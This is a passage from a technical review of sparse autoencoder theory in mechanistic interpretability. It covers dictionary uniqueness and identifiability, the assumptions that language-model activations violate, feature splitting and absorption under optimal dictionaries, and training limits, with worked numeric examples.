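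The limit appears to matter in practice, at least for the training method Chen and colleagues analysed, which sets each latent's bias to control how often it fires. In a synthetic test with 256 features, where $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 6.25 percent, the share of features the method recovered dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached that level.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery under even greater sparsity, as the chance of more than one feature being active approaches zero, provided that no two feature directions have a positive cosine. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also gives conditions, including feature sparsity, under which the dictionary with the lowest loss matches the true features.

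### The same dictionary from two training runs

A weaker form of uniqueness can be tested on real activations, because it only asks whether two training runs give the same result. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that two autoencoders will have nearly the same dictionary and codes if four conditions hold:

- Both have a low reconstruction error.
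- Latents occur in varied combinations, and no two always fire together.
- The strengths of the active latents vary enough.
- The restricted isometry property holds, at least approximately, for the combinations that actually occur.

Even with a stable dictionary, the active latents may not be unique. Nelson and colleagues construct a stable dictionary for which every continuous encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs.

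An autoencoder designed to meet the conditions allows negative values, penalises overlap between latents that are likely to fire together, and refines its code in several steps. On synthetic data with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, matched directions from two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.999, compared with 0.606 for an ordinary TopK autoencoder. On activations from Pythia-160M, the new design reached 0.797, slightly below TopK's 0.813. Simply allowing negative values in TopK gave the most stable dictionaries, at 0.873.

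Nelson and colleagues attribute the shortfall on real activations mainly to optimisation, but failure to meet the theorem's conditions may contribute just as much. The theorem guarantees close agreement only as reconstruction error approaches zero, and the new design's error was 0.148 on Pythia, compared with 0.001 on the synthetic data.

### Conditions that language models violate

All the uniqueness theorems require features to occur in varied combinations, and most of the older ones also assume that features are independent. Language meets neither condition, because a feature for a particular word starting with S always occurs with the feature for "starts with S", and some combinations of topics may never occur. *Priors in Time* (2025) adds that correlations between concepts change with the context and that activations involve more concepts as a text goes on, so a single set of feature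 frequencies can't describe every position in a text. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) makes a similar objection and directly models how earlier tokens influence later ones.

Part of the activation may not be sparse. *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* added a small linear component with 24 dimensions alongside the autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. This reduced the number of latents that fire on a large share of inputs by up to 84 percent and improved sparse probing. If some of the activation is dense, no dictionary can describe all of it with a few latents. Features that lie on curves or surfaces also break the assumption that features form a fixed list of directions.

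Dictionaries are not unique in practice either. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared two dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting point, and found that they shared just 30 percent of their features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) presents evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete and that latents in large ones can be divided further. For example, an "Einstein" latent can be divided into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

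### When the best dictionary is the wrong one

When a theorem's conditions don't hold, its guarantee is lost, but the result may still be correct. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) instead gives conditions that every optimal dictionary must meet, whatever the data. The analysis covers the L1 penalty with an ideal encoder.

One condition for an optimal dictionary concerns pairs of latents. Let $\bar{a}_j$ be the value of latent $j$ minus its average over all inputs. Then $-\cos(w_i, w_j)$ must lie within the range of $\bar{a}_j/|\min \bar{a}_j|$ over the inputs on which latent $i$ is inactive.

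Suppose that a latent for birds fires with a value of 1 on 5 percent of inputs, and only when a latent for animals also fires. Subtracting its average of 0.05 and then dividing by 0.05 gives 19 when it fires and −1 when it doesn't. When the animal latent doesn't fire, neither does the bird latent, so the only possible value is −1. The cosine between the two latents must therefore be 1, so they have the same direction. A dictionary with separate directions for animals and birds can't be optimal, so training will split or absorb the animal latent.

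The apparent contradiction with the hierarchical theorem of Peng and colleagues comes from a difference in objectives. They minimise reconstruction error for a fixed number of active latents, while the L1 objective also penalises total activation. A lemma in *C²R* extends the preference for splitting and absorption to TopK, but with TopK, activating one fewer latent lowers the loss only if another latent can use the freed slot.

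Dorrell also shows that very wide dictionaries are easier to optimise but no more informative. For $N$ activations, one can find a dictionary with at least $N(N+1)/2$ latents by solving a convex problem, in which every local minimum is also a global one. The values in a code always add up to at least the length of the reconstruction, and their sum equals it only if all the active latents point the same way. The optimal dictionary is therefore of a definite kind, essentially a lookup table with a separate latent for each direction in which an activation points.

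### Structured event regimes

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* (ICML 2026) separates faults in the objective from faults in training by analysing the loss averaged over the whole distribution of activations, which excludes the effects of limited data and poor optimisation. It models activations as sums of fixed directions with positive strengths. It then measures how much of the residual, the part of an activation not yet explained, projects onto a candidate direction above the sparsity threshold.

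A small calculation shows why this matters. Let $r$ be the residual, and add a latent with direction $w$ whose activity costs $2\tau$ per unit. Its best value is $r \cdot w - \tau$ if that is positive, and zero otherwise. The latent then reduces the loss by

$$\big(\max(0,\; r \cdot w - \tau)\big)^2,$$

so the first latent to add is the one for which the average of this quantity is largest.

Suppose that two perpendicular features of strength 1 each occur alone on 10 percent of inputs and together on 5 percent, and that $\tau$ is 0.5. A latent for $f_1$ reduces the average loss by $0.15 \times 0.5^2 = 0.0375$. A latent along $f_1 + f_2$ has a projection of 1.414 when both are present and 0.707 when either is alone, so it reduces the loss by

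$$0.05 \times 0.914^2 + 0.2 \times 0.207^2 = 0.050.$$

The objective prefers the merged latent, although the features occur separately four times as often as together.

The loss can also be lower with splitting. Suppose that every input contains an animal feature and either a bird or a fish feature, each half the time. All three features are perpendicular and have strength 1. At a threshold of 0.9, a latent for animals reduces the loss by 0.01, while a latent for the sum of "animal" and "bird" reduces it by 0.132. Neither example involves training.

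According to the paper, absorption arises sequentially because each latent changes the residual left for the next. In the first example, suppose the merged latent stays as it is and the autoencoder adds one for $f_1$. When both features are present, the remaining projection on $f_1$ is 0.354, which is below the threshold, so the new latent does not fire. When $f_1$ is alone, the projection is 0.854 and the latent fires, so it represents "$f_1$ without $f_2$". The paper explains some differences between random seeds in the same way, since a different early choice leaves a different residual.

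It also distinguishes recovering a feature's direction from recovering the inputs on which the feature occurs. In general, neither implies the other. In the hierarchical theorem, for example, a latent can fire on the right inputs with the wrong direction, and some TopK latents have the right direction but almost never fire. The two kinds of recovery coincide only in what the paper calls structured event regimes. In one such regime, a single feature dominates the events that make a latent fire. In another, the learned directions form a regular simplex, with the same angle between every pair. Outside these regimes, the objective can favour directions that help reconstruction but match no feature.

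Even if the objective favoured the correct dictionary, an ordinary encoder might not activate its latents on the right inputs. It only compares a weighted sum with a threshold, so it can't reproduce an ideal rule that requires, for instance, a latent to fire only when that sum is in a middle range.

Training may also fail to find the dictionary that minimises the objective. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) covers 3,300 autoencoders trained on synthetic data with nested features, at 11 degrees of nesting, five sparsity penalties and three widths, with 20 random starts for each combination. It cautions that predictions of merging apply to the global minimum, which trained autoencoders do not necessarily reach. A proof that the best dictionary does or does not match the true features is therefore not enough to predict the dictionary that a training run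 will produce.
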